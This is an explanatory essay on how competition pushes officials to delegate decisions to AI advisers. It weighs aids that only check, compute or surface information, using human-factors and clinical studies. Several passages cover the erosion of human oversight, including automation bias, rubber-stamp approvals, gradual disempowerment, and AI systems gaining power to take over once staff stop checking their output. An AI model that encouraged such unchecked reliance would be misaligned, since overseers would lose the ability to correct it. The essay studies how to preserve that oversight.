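# Decision aids that check, calculate or inform without recommending, as an answer to the delegation trap

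## The delegation trap and the proposal to narrow what AI aids do

A decision aid helps a person choose but leaves the choice to them. Examples include a checklist, a weather forecast and a program that reads a scan alongside the doctor. AI makes such aids far more capable, and does the same for the person's competitors. In the delegation trap, people must use AI advisers to keep pace with AI-run rivals, and by doing so hand over the decisions they meant to keep. "Delegation trap" is a descriptive phrase rather than an established term, and the closest published arguments have other names.

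One response to the delegation trap is to keep the AI and narrow what it does. A narrow-scope aid checks, calculates or informs, but does not recommend an action or carry one out. Whether that is enough depends on who actually decides when people use such an aid, and on whether they still decide in time to matter.

In a hypothetical case, a government crisis desk receives a report that a rival's AI-run cyber units have entered the power grid. The desk has 60 minutes to respond. The official in charge can isolate part of the grid, warn the rival, retaliate or wait.

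### How advice turns into delegation

The trouble starts with the rival's speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He has an interest in this forecast, since he runs Anthropic, an AI company that wants to build such systems. If he is right, the rival's systems could do 10 to 100 hours of human staff work in the desk's single hour. A guest whom Luisa Rodriguez interviewed about AI in war argued that armies divide into squads, platoons and companies mainly because human cognition is limited, and that AI could also coordinate forces faster and on a larger scale than people can.

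So the desk takes on an AI adviser. Within 5 minutes of receiving the server logs, the adviser recommends isolating the northern section of the grid. A recommendation here means an output that names the action to take or ranks the actions so that one comes first. At this point the official has given nothing up, because she can read the reasoning and refuse.

But suppose the recommendation rests on 40,000 lines of logs, and the desk's analysts need 90 minutes to go through them but have only 55. They can sample the lines, which will catch a gross error but probably miss a planted one, or they can trust the adviser. They could also have a second AI check the first, but then they would have to decide whether to trust the second.

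After twenty such nights on which the advice turned out well, the official can approve it without effort, but to refuse it she needs a justification that she has no time to prepare. She is also held responsible for the damage if she overrules a good recommendation, whereas if she approves a bad one, she has followed procedure. Her approval becomes a formality, even though the order is still issued in her name.

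Automation researchers call part of this last step automation bias. Perry World House, in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, defines it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, or to delegate too much thinking to it, despite contradictory evidence. The institute warns that in national security this bias makes accidents, misjudgements and unintended escalation more likely.

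People can fall into the delegation trap even when the adviser is neither hostile nor mistaken. A good adviser may well lead them into it sooner than a poor one, because people stop checking a source that never seems to fail. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, from the HBS AI Institute, raises the worry that in ordinary office work, a seemingly perfect AI partner might slowly weaken the skills and attention that oversight needs.

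### The nearest published arguments

Ajeya Cotra, who led grant-making on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, calls the end state the "obsolescence regime", a world in which people and organisations that decline to rely on AI for their decisions lose out to those that rely on it. The blog Planned Obsolescence is based on this idea. Cotra writes in *What we're doing here* that the blog's purpose is to think ahead to a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. This can happen without a machine seizing power, because a board or a general staff could keep its legal right to decide and still lose to its rivals if it decided without AI.

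Speaking to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a similar dilemma inside AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI systems increasingly in their own safety work. Checking everything the systems produce would slow progress, but if staff stop checking, they give the systems the power to take over. Cotra proposes using techniques for controlling, aligning and inspecting the systems until people can feel good about relying on their output. Narrowing the systems' job is instead meant to reduce how much people need to trust them.

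Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of human influence across whole societies, which they call "gradual disempowerment". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) recounts how they contrast it with the older picture of a sudden loss of human control. In their account, modest improvements in AI are enough to cause it. As AI takes over more of the work that keeps economies, cultures and states running, people lose influence over each of them, and a loss in one leads to losses in the others, until the change is in effect irreversible. The delegation trap happens on a much smaller scale, at one desk in one hour, but it could be one of the ways gradual disempowerment advances if it happens at enough desks.

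A scenario in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-scale risks from AI, shows the role of competition most clearly. Companies close to full automation work faster and handle more deals, until almost every company has either automated completely or shut down. Companies hand over work partly to speed up their internal operations and partly because automated companies come to prefer trading with each other, since they close deals faster that way. An organisation that keeps people in charge is therefore slower and also loses customers and suppliers. By the end, board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

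*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells this story and adds that company rules requiring a "human in the loop" quietly become metrics kept for show once the rules threaten competitiveness, much like the crisis desk's rubber stamp. The essay *Keep The Future Human* asks what happens in war when generals must constantly defer to AI, or simply put it in charge, to avoid giving the enemy a decisive advantage. All of these are scenarios and arguments, so they show that the trap is coherent but not how often anyone will fall into it.

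There is also a serious case that few people will delegate decisions to AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting them happen at different speeds, so transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. If that is right, the rival's ministries and armies will also adopt AI slowly, and much of the pressure to delegate disappears. Some would remain, because an economy can adopt AI slowly on average while a few activities, including cyber operations, move at machine speed, and the crisis desk has to deal with those. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes a different assumption, shared by the gradual scenarios, that technological progress will be uninterrupted. The trap doesn't depend on that assumption, because a halt in progress would not help an official whose rival already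 acts faster than the desk can check.

### Check, compute, surface

Refusing AI help altogether would avoid the trap but give up large benefits. Since Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* of 1954, a large body of research has shown that statistical prediction can beat human judgement in some domains. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, wants people to have those gains, but can also see competition between companies and states driving adoption until people are out of the loop entirely. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more hopeful about AI that improves people's understanding. It suggests that such AI could help people keep pace with a faster and more complicated world, make informed decisions in time and avoid unforced errors.

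The narrow-scope proposal tries to secure the understanding without the handover. It allows an aid three functions.

An aid that checks takes a claim or decision that someone else has made and tests it against evidence or rules. If it does nothing else, it is a verification-only aid. An aid that computes works out what would follow from the options and assumptions a person supplies. Older proposals for "tool AI" and the more recent "Scientist AI" are of this kind. An aid that surfaces considerations shows the person a fact, question or risk they may have missed.

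On the crisis desk, the differences would look like this:

| Kind of aid | Its output |
|---|---|
| Checking | "Two of the three server logs support the report's claim about the rival; the third has a 12-minute gap." |
| Computing | "Isolating the northern section would cut off about 400,000 homes for six hours and put two hospitals on generators." |
| Surfacing | "A maintenance contractor had remote access to the same substations tonight." |
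| Recommending | "Isolate the northern section." |
| Executing | "Northern section offline since 02:14." |

Before recommending "isolate the northern section", an AI system has to decide whether the report is sound, estimate what each option would do, and weigh leaving 400,000 homes without power against the risk of a wider blackout. The official receives only the recommendation. Narrow-scope aids give her the results of the first two steps and leave the weighing to her, because it depends on the government's values and she is accountable for them.

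Her decisions may be worse as a result. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* reports on chess players who received either "action signals", which gave them the answer, or "attention signals", which only prompted them to think harder. Action signals improved the immediate move more, but they replaced the players' judgement, and play suffered on later moves without AI input. Attention signals complemented the players' judgement, and the moves that followed were stronger. This is only weak evidence about cyberattacks, where, unlike in chess, information may be hidden or forged, but it suggests that the form of the help matters as well as its accuracy.

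### Who decides, and how fast

A signature proves little about who made a decision. Three measurements get closer.

The simplest test of an aid's influence is to change its output, keep everything else the same, and count how often the decision changes. Suppose 100 officials work through the crisis file with an output of "isolate" and 100 similar officials work through it with an output of "wait". If 85 of the first group and 15 of the second isolate the grid, the output has moved the result by 70 percentage points. A large swing can be appropriate, since the decision ought to change when a checking aid finds that a log is forged. The swing becomes worrying when it is just as large for outputs that are wrong or that the official had good evidence to doubt.

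Next comes the evidence threshold: how much evidence a person requires before saying yes. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies decisions under uncertainty, calls it the criterion, and keeps it apart from sensitivity, the ability to tell true alarms from false ones. Both can be calculated from two rates, the share of true alarms that a person accepts (H) and the share of false alarms that the person accepts (F):

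sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose an official working alone accepts 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones. Her sensitivity is 1.68 and her criterion is 0. With an aid, she accepts 90% of true alarms and 35% of false ones. Her sensitivity is practically unchanged at 1.67, but her criterion has fallen to −0.45, which means the aid has made her readier to accept alarms without helping her tell true ones from false ones. Counting only the attacks she caught would make this look like an improvement.

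That matters because the threshold reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse, retaliating against an innocent party or failing to answer a real attack. The threshold should change if the stakes change. But if it shifts because of how a screen presents a number, the official has lost control of part of the decision, even though the aid recommended nothing.

The last measurement is how well people do when the aid is wrong, which average accuracy can hide. An official who approves every output of an aid that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, perhaps well above her unaided record, but she will be wrong whenever the aid is. In a clinic these failures may be scattered more or less at random, but a rival has every reason to find out what fools the aid and produce it on purpose. The remaining 5% therefore deserves far more weight in strategic rivalry than its share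 suggests.

People over-rely on an aid when they follow it when it is wrong and they would have done better alone, and under-rely on it when they ignore it when it is right. Both mistakes are easy to spot with a recommending system, since the person either follows its advice or doesn't. A narrow-scope aid can be wrong in less obvious ways. It might pass a forged log, give the wrong number of homes, or mention the contractor but omit the hospitals. Following it then means basing a decision on the faulty output. An official could avoid over-reliance entirely by never looking at the screen, but she would lose everything the aid gets right, and the rival would keep its lead.

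The measure of speed is the decision cycle, the time from the first report of an event to an authorised response. It includes the time people spend reading, arguing, checking and signing, as well as the software's running time. An aid that returns twelve considerations almost instantly but sets off half an hour of discussion has lengthened the cycle. The crisis desk has to finish within 60 minutes, before its options close, but it does not have to match the rival's speed at every step.

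Either test is easy to pass alone. If the official automatically signs what the recommending adviser proposes, the desk can respond in about 7 minutes, but the official has decided very little. If the analysts check the whole recommendation first, the official really does decide, but about 95 minutes after the report came in, which is 35 minutes past the one-hour limit. A narrow-scope aid has to let the desk respond within the hour while the official still decides by their own judgement.

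## Where informing ends and recommending begins

Information turns into a recommendation somewhere between "isolating the northern section would cut off about 400,000 homes" and "isolate the northern section". The narrow-scope proposal assumes that designers can find that point and that people are better off if an aid stops short of it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have argued about both assumptions for decades, mostly in relation to pilots and plant operators.

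Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed an influential model in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided the work that automation can take over into four stages, which follow the steps a person takes when dealing with a situation.

| Stage | In a hospital | On the crisis desk |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Flags abnormal symptoms | Finds the contractor's remote session in the logs |
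| Analysing information | Combines the symptoms into a diagnosis | Estimates how many homes would lose power |
| Selecting an action | Recommends a treatment | Recommends isolating the northern section |
| Carrying out the action | Runs the infusion pump | Opens the circuit breakers |

Raising a consideration belongs mostly to the first stage and computing consequences to the second. Checking a claim is also analysis, since the aid compares the claim with evidence. Checking a draft decision is harder to classify. For example, the official might draft an order to isolate the grid, and the aid might report that the order exceeds her legal powers. The aid has then analysed a document, but its output also counts against one particular action.

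The model also covers how much of the work is automated at each stage, which can range from a little to nearly all of it. At the action-selection stage, for example, software might offer several options, or pick one and let a person veto it. The narrow-scope proposal limits which stages are automated, but not how much of the work is automated within them. An aid could meet the proposal's terms in full and still do the entire analysis, and an official who receives a finished diagnosis that she cannot inspect may have little left to decide.

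### What is happening, or what to do

Sarter and Schroeder directly tested the distinction between informing and recommending in a flight simulator in 2001. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tailplane can cause a stall, but the two kinds of stall require almost opposite recoveries, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make the stall worse.

The researchers divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group flew without an aid, one had a status display, which showed what was happening, and one had a command display, which showed instructions for what to do. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Across approaches, the researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the icing condition was familiar, when the ice appeared and whether the pilot used the autopilot.

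Accurate information from either the status display or the command display helped pilots handle the ice. With inaccurate information, both groups did worse than pilots who had no aid. The drop in performance was especially large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Command displays may have done more harm because they give the pilot the response. A pilot with a status display has to work it out, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as the display implies.

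Two other experiments support this. Crocoll and Coury compared status information with recommendations in an aircraft-identification task in 1990, and Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman made a similar comparison in a simulated military command task in 2007. In both, people's performance suffered more from wrong recommendations than from wrong information.

This is decent evidence for preferring information to recommendations when an aid may be wrong, although nine pilots per group is a small sample. It isn't evidence that information is safe. Pilots also performed worse with the status display than with no aid, and a rival who can forge logs can corrupt a status report as easily as a command.

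Even modest help can attract over-reliance. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulated air-traffic task in which participants had two aids, one that highlighted aircraft that might be on conflicting courses and another that was more highly automated. The highlighting could help when only the more automated aid failed. When the highlighting failed as well, participants were worse at detecting the failure, which suggests that they had used the highlights to decide where to look.

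### Eighteen experiments and a critical boundary

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the broader claim that the more a system automates, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch, which statistically combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it reached a later stage or did more of the work within a stage.

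Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the team used ranks. For each experiment they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked them again from worst to best performance, and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Without ties, the formula is:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Three conditions can be compared in three pairs. If performance improves with every step up in automation, the more automated condition does better in all three pairs and tau is 1. If it does worse in one pair, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. If every step up makes performance worse, tau is −1. Ties require an adjusted formula, which gives a tau of 0.82 if the most automated condition did best and the other two tied.

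Routine performance tended to improve as automation increased, with an average tau of about +0.51 across 16 experiments. Performance after the automation failed tended to get worse, with an average tau of about −0.34 across nine experiments. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, also tended to fall as automation increased, with a tau of −0.29.

In those nine experiments, "failed" means that the automation broke down completely after working well for a while, and people had to do the job by hand. The team counted following wrong advice separately, as a sign of poor situation awareness. For the crisis desk, then, the −0.34 applies to the adviser going offline, and the icing experiment is a better guide to what happens when its advice is wrong.

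The team next picked out six experiments, including the icing study, that compared support for analysis with support for selecting an action. In this group the tau for routine performance rose to +0.68, and the tau after a breakdown fell to −0.90. They concluded that a critical boundary separates the two kinds of support. They suggested that people who still choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation and can take over more easily.

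The evidence for that −0.90 is weaker than it looks. The icing study contributed no breakdown result, and judging from the published values, −0.90 seems to be the average of only two experiments, which scored −0.82 and −1.00. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis team found the boundary while searching their results for something that would explain the differences between studies, so it needs to be confirmed with new data.

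Ranks also leave out the size of an effect. A slight delay and a disaster count equally if each is statistically significant, and a real difference that a small experiment fails to detect becomes a tie. The average gives every study the same weight, whatever its size. The team also used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The result for breakdowns had a p-value of 0.03, which would be about 0.06 in a two-sided test, above the usual 0.05 cut-off. The synthesis makes a trade-off between routine and breakdown performance credible, at least for simple tasks, but a designer can't use it to estimate how much safety an aid loses by moving from analysis to recommendation.

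### The objection from the control room

Most of the participants in those experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning counted only four studies out of the 18 that had recruited anyone else, and the military participants in one of those four were not experts in the task. Of the four, only the icing study found better routine performance with more automation. Only a study of air traffic controllers measured how well people did the main task by hand after a breakdown, and it found no significant loss.

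In their 2018 presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed two experiments from 2002 on software that guides nuclear control room operators through written procedures. In the first, automation made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on how people handled failures, their workload or their situation awareness. However, the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone.

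*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the second, more realistic experiment in full. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, with the procedure software set to four different degrees of automation. During a routine test of the pressure relief system, one valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a second valve to block the leak, and to repeat this when a later disturbance, and then an automatic reactor shutdown, involved the faulty valve again. More automation had no detectable effect on how well crews handled the fault or on their workload, and their measured situation awareness went up.

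Wickens and colleagues replied that the procedure software should have failed, not the valve. Because the software kept working, a crew with more automation simply had more help. They also criticised the awareness measure because it asked operators how important various readings were, not what the readings had been. The experiment included no measure of routine performance, and eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased.

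Jamieson and Skraaning answered the point about numbers by adding data from two more scenarios, and still found no effect on response time or task performance. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) continued the argument about what counts as a failure, using three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definition. In one of them, the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a faulty altimeter fed false readings to an automatic throttle that was otherwise working as designed.

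That case matters for strategic rivalry because a forged log would reach the crisis desk in the same way, through software that is working correctly. The stuck valve was different, because it was a real fault in the plant and the crews' software did not mislead them about it. The control-room results therefore give good reason to doubt that automation always dulls skilled people, but they do little to undermine the icing result, in which the aid itself gave professionals false information. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled how far the lumberjack effect applies to complex workplaces. A designer can reasonably treat the boundary between analysis and recommendation as a default that allows exceptions.

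### Hard cases

The border is also harder to locate in working systems than in a table. For a 1998 control-room study, experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classifications from records of what the automatic devices had done, they could get almost any result, depending on the index they chose. According to a US aviation report they quote, several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation, then revised them because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that don't fit a simple ranking.

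To judge whether a decision aid avoids the delegation trap, it helps to ask who weighed the outcomes against each other and what the official can still choose after seeing the output.

An aid that lists isolate, warn, wait and retaliate in order of overall merit has made a recommendation, even if the list is headed "options for consideration". The order depends on how much a blackout matters compared with a breach, so the ranking already includes a judgment about that. If the official can instead sort a table by homes affected, or by the chance of expelling the intruders, she makes the comparison herself. The table's initial order still matters, because on a busy night she may never change it. A ranked list of explanations for the intrusion remains analysis, because it doesn't put any action first.

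A risk score looks like pure analysis until someone draws a red line on it. Suppose the aid puts the probability of a real attack at 35%, and the official must decide whether to isolate the grid. Let F be the cost of isolating it over a false alarm and M the cost of failing to isolate it in a real attack, each measured against the right response. On average, isolating is the better choice when:

probability of attack > F ÷ (F + M)

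If missing an attack is four times as bad as a needless blackout, the threshold should be 20%, and she should isolate. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should be 50%, and she should wait. A supplier who marks every score above 50% in red has decided that the mistakes are equally bad, and has set the official's evidence threshold for her. If the tool shows the same score without a threshold, or with one she set herself before the crisis, she makes that judgement. A score can also count as a decision in law, whatever it is called. The EU's highest court has treated a credit score as a decision in its own right where lenders drew heavily on it.

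An aid can also leave only one option without recommending it. Suppose it tells the official that the line to the rival's government is dead, that retaliation requires a cabinet vote which nobody can hold within the hour, and that waiting is "not viable". Only isolation is left. She can verify the first two claims, and if they are true, circumstances have narrowed her choice. But "not viable" is a judgement about how much risk to accept. An aid that kept to analysis would estimate the intruders' chance of reaching the control system if she waits, for example 60%, and she could then decide whether to take the risk.

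### Removing options without choosing one

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) built an aid that removes the options it rates as poor and makes a person choose among the rest. They tested it on 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game.

The game is played on a grid of 100 forest tiles. At each step the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the others. An AI trained on the game rates every burning tile as a possible target. The aid rescales the ratings so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0, and keeps the tiles rated within a set distance, ε, of the best. The other burning tiles fade on the screen, and the player cannot select them. The aid also adds a little random noise to the ratings so the set of tiles on offer changes smoothly as ε changes.

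In a version of the method for the crisis desk, without the noise, the AI might rate isolate at 1, warn at 0.93, wait at 0.60 and retaliate at 0. With ε at 1, the official could choose any of the four actions, and the aid would give her no help. At 0.5 she could isolate, warn or wait, and at 0.1 she could only isolate or warn. At 0.05 she could only isolate, so the aid would in effect be giving an order. Changing ε can therefore take the aid from no influence to complete control, while the screen looks much the same.

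The researchers tried settings across the whole range, with 400 games at each. They also designed a search algorithm that tests the middle of each range, drops the ranges that do badly and splits the promising ones in half. It found a good setting more efficiently than an even search. An ε of around 0.1 gave the best results. Players with that menu scored 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone.

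Players did better than both unaided people and the AI alone, without having to judge when to trust the AI. Most of the gain came from the machine, though. By these figures, the AI alone would have beaten unaided people by about 28%, so the players' remaining freedom to choose added less than two percentage points. Straitouri and colleagues describe the task as a toy game and say that high-stakes uses would have to take safety into account. In the game, the AI was also much better than the people, and no opponent was trying to corrupt its ratings. If a rival corrupted them, the right response might disappear from the menu, and an official who saw the mistake could not correct it, whereas she could refuse an ordinary recommendation.

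In the four-stage model, this aid works at the action-selection stage. Its output isn't a recommendation in the strict sense, because it neither names an action nor puts one first. But the aid isn't narrow-scope either, because it enforces its own ranking of the options.

An aid can remove options and still leave people in control if people decide what to remove. A government might rule in advance that nobody may retaliate on the basis of a single source. An aid that locks the retaliation option under that rule is applying a decision that accountable people made and can change. But if the aid locks the option because its own rating is too low, the official loses the choice through a judgement that nobody at the desk made or even saw.

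## Aids that check claims and draft decisions

Of the three functions of a narrow-scope aid, checking seems to take the least away from the people who use it. Before the official decides, an aid might test the report's claim that the intruders belong to the rival. After she drafts an order to isolate the northern section, it might check the order for mistakes.

If a claim check fails, the official reasons carefully from false information. She is better placed when a review of her draft is wrong, because she can compare it with her own reasoning, though she may also cling to that reasoning when an objection is sound. An objection to a draft also counts against a particular action, so when a decision has only two possible answers, objecting to one amounts to recommending the other.

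### Checking a claim before anyone decides

The most detailed experiments on claim checking come from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker and varied how much of its work people could see. Online workers judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers scored their judgments against the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.

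The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model far weaker than those of late 2026. It worked in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations.
4. Explain what the quotations imply about each claim.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The team ran this process 50 times for each sentence, threw out the badly formatted runs and kept the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs returned "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

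Across all the sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the average worker 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the workers' majority vote beat it by about 11 percentage points. Those 280 sentences matter most here because they are where people still have something to add and where the AI's conclusion is most likely to mislead them.

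The main experiment had ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection from the fact-checker's output. The table compares each aided group's accuracy on the 280 sentences with the unaided group's.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
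| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change |
| Quotations and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Two fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

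The second row shows the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3% from 67.3% for unaided people. People in this group saw search results and quotations, without any reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, they were right 79.3% of the time, against 71.3% for unaided people. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be chance.

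People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They over-relied on the AI even though they saw an on-screen warning that the fact-check could be misleading. The over-reliance persisted in a follow-up experiment, where the researchers offered to double accurate workers' pay.

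As with the status display in the icing experiment, the likely explanation is that people who have only the quotations must still work out the answer themselves.

The result supports the narrow-scope proposal, but not as strongly as the table suggests. "Wrong" refers to the AI's final verdict, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the quotations behind a wrong verdict may have been sound. The quotations were also all genuine, because a program confirmed that they matched the search results word for word. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people cope with forged evidence, which a rival would supply. An aid can also steer people by choosing which genuine evidence to show them.

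The benefit was also temporary. When the team later returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, apparently through practice. Search results and quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Professional analysts on a crisis desk may resemble the practised workers, in which case an evidence display would add little to their accuracy and a verdict could reduce it. But an analyst who sees a real attack on the grid once in a career is a novice at that task, even if they are experienced in others.

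The most accurate arrangement is awkward for anyone who wants people to stay in charge, because the AI decided 1,638 of the 1,918 cases, or about 85%. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62%, and had workers with search results and quotations vote on the rest. This hybrid was right 91.3% of the time, better than the AI or the workers alone. People who rated every sentence themselves were less accurate than the AI, even with help. An organisation that cares only about accuracy could take these results as a reason to hand most of its decisions to AI and keep a few people for the doubtful ones.

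An evidence display also works only if people read the evidence. In earlier studies of AI systems that linked to their sources, few people clicked the links. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the documents on the same screen. They gave 208 people eight claims to assess, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents to open. Two groups also saw a written explanation, either of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. For each claim, participants either used the AI's verdict or said the claim needed more research.

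About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants named the evidence as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, the explanation for 51.8% and the verdict for 41.1%. The type of explanation did not affect how often people used the AI's verdict. Overall, they used it 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong.

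The explanations seemed to reduce checking, apparently by replacing some of the reading. Among people who had no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. Because every participant saw the verdict, the experiment can't confirm DeepMind's finding that evidence works best without a verdict. But it does give designers a reason to show people evidence directly rather than put it behind a link.

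Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources to avoid bias. Participants tried to judge each document's reliability from its format and language, and most often from its use of statistics. Some trusted a document more because it contained numbers. A forger can easily add numbers, so a crisis desk would need to know where each piece of evidence came from and how the aid had confirmed its origin.

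### Reviewing a decision that someone has already made

Penda Health, a network of private clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to catch clinicians' mistakes. Whenever a clinician finishes part of a patient's electronic record, such as the diagnosis or prescription, and moves on, the tool sends the record to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The response is green for no concern, yellow for moderate concern and red for serious concern. A red alert opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge. The alert also suggests what to do, so AI Consult is not a verification-only aid.

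The first large study of this version was favourable. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians then rated a sample of the records without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At follow-up, 3.8% of their patients were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, and staff from OpenAI and Penda wrote it together.

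A randomised trial followed within days of the study's end. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult. Clinicians with the tool again produced better records. An expert panel was more likely to approve of their notes, diagnoses and treatment plans.

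The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. The results make an effect that large unlikely, but they can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

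Both studies found better records and neither found a clear improvement in patients' health, so they agree more than their headlines suggest. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which makes a benefit hard to detect. Clinicians could also copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so an expert who reads a good treatment plan can't be sure that the clinician reasoned better. The same would be true of a well-drafted order from the crisis desk.

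The trial also shows how clinicians responded to the AI's objections. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised a red alert, and judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Under-reliance was a far larger problem than over-reliance, because even if all 195 full acceptances were unjustified, the other 521 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had set aside some or all of the advice.

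Penda's managers had met the same problem in the earlier study. They responded by tracking how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved, telling each clinician how their rate compared with their colleagues', and offering coaching. The share of these visits fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at about 40% among those without it. The reduction in diagnostic and treatment errors was also larger after this campaign began.

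That was probably good for patients, but it changes who decides. Although the clinician could still disagree with a red alert, each disagreement now counted against her in a ranking. An institution can give a checking aid this kind of authority without changing its software. If an official's superiors review every flag she overrides, she has to justify refusal but not compliance, much as she would with an adviser that recommends decisions.

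Korom and colleagues also say that timing matters a great deal. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable retracting it. On the crisis desk, an official would be similarly reluctant to change her advice if the review arrived after she had briefed her minister.

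### A safety net with a second reader

In German breast screening, two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images independently. If either finds something suspicious, they confer with a senior colleague to decide whether to call the woman back for further tests. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied what happened when 12 screening sites added AI to this process. Their study, PRAIM, covered 2021 to 2023, and the radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination.

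The system included an alert that its maker calls a safety net. It appeared only if a radiologist had judged the images normal and the AI had rated them highly suspicious. It marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in the group.

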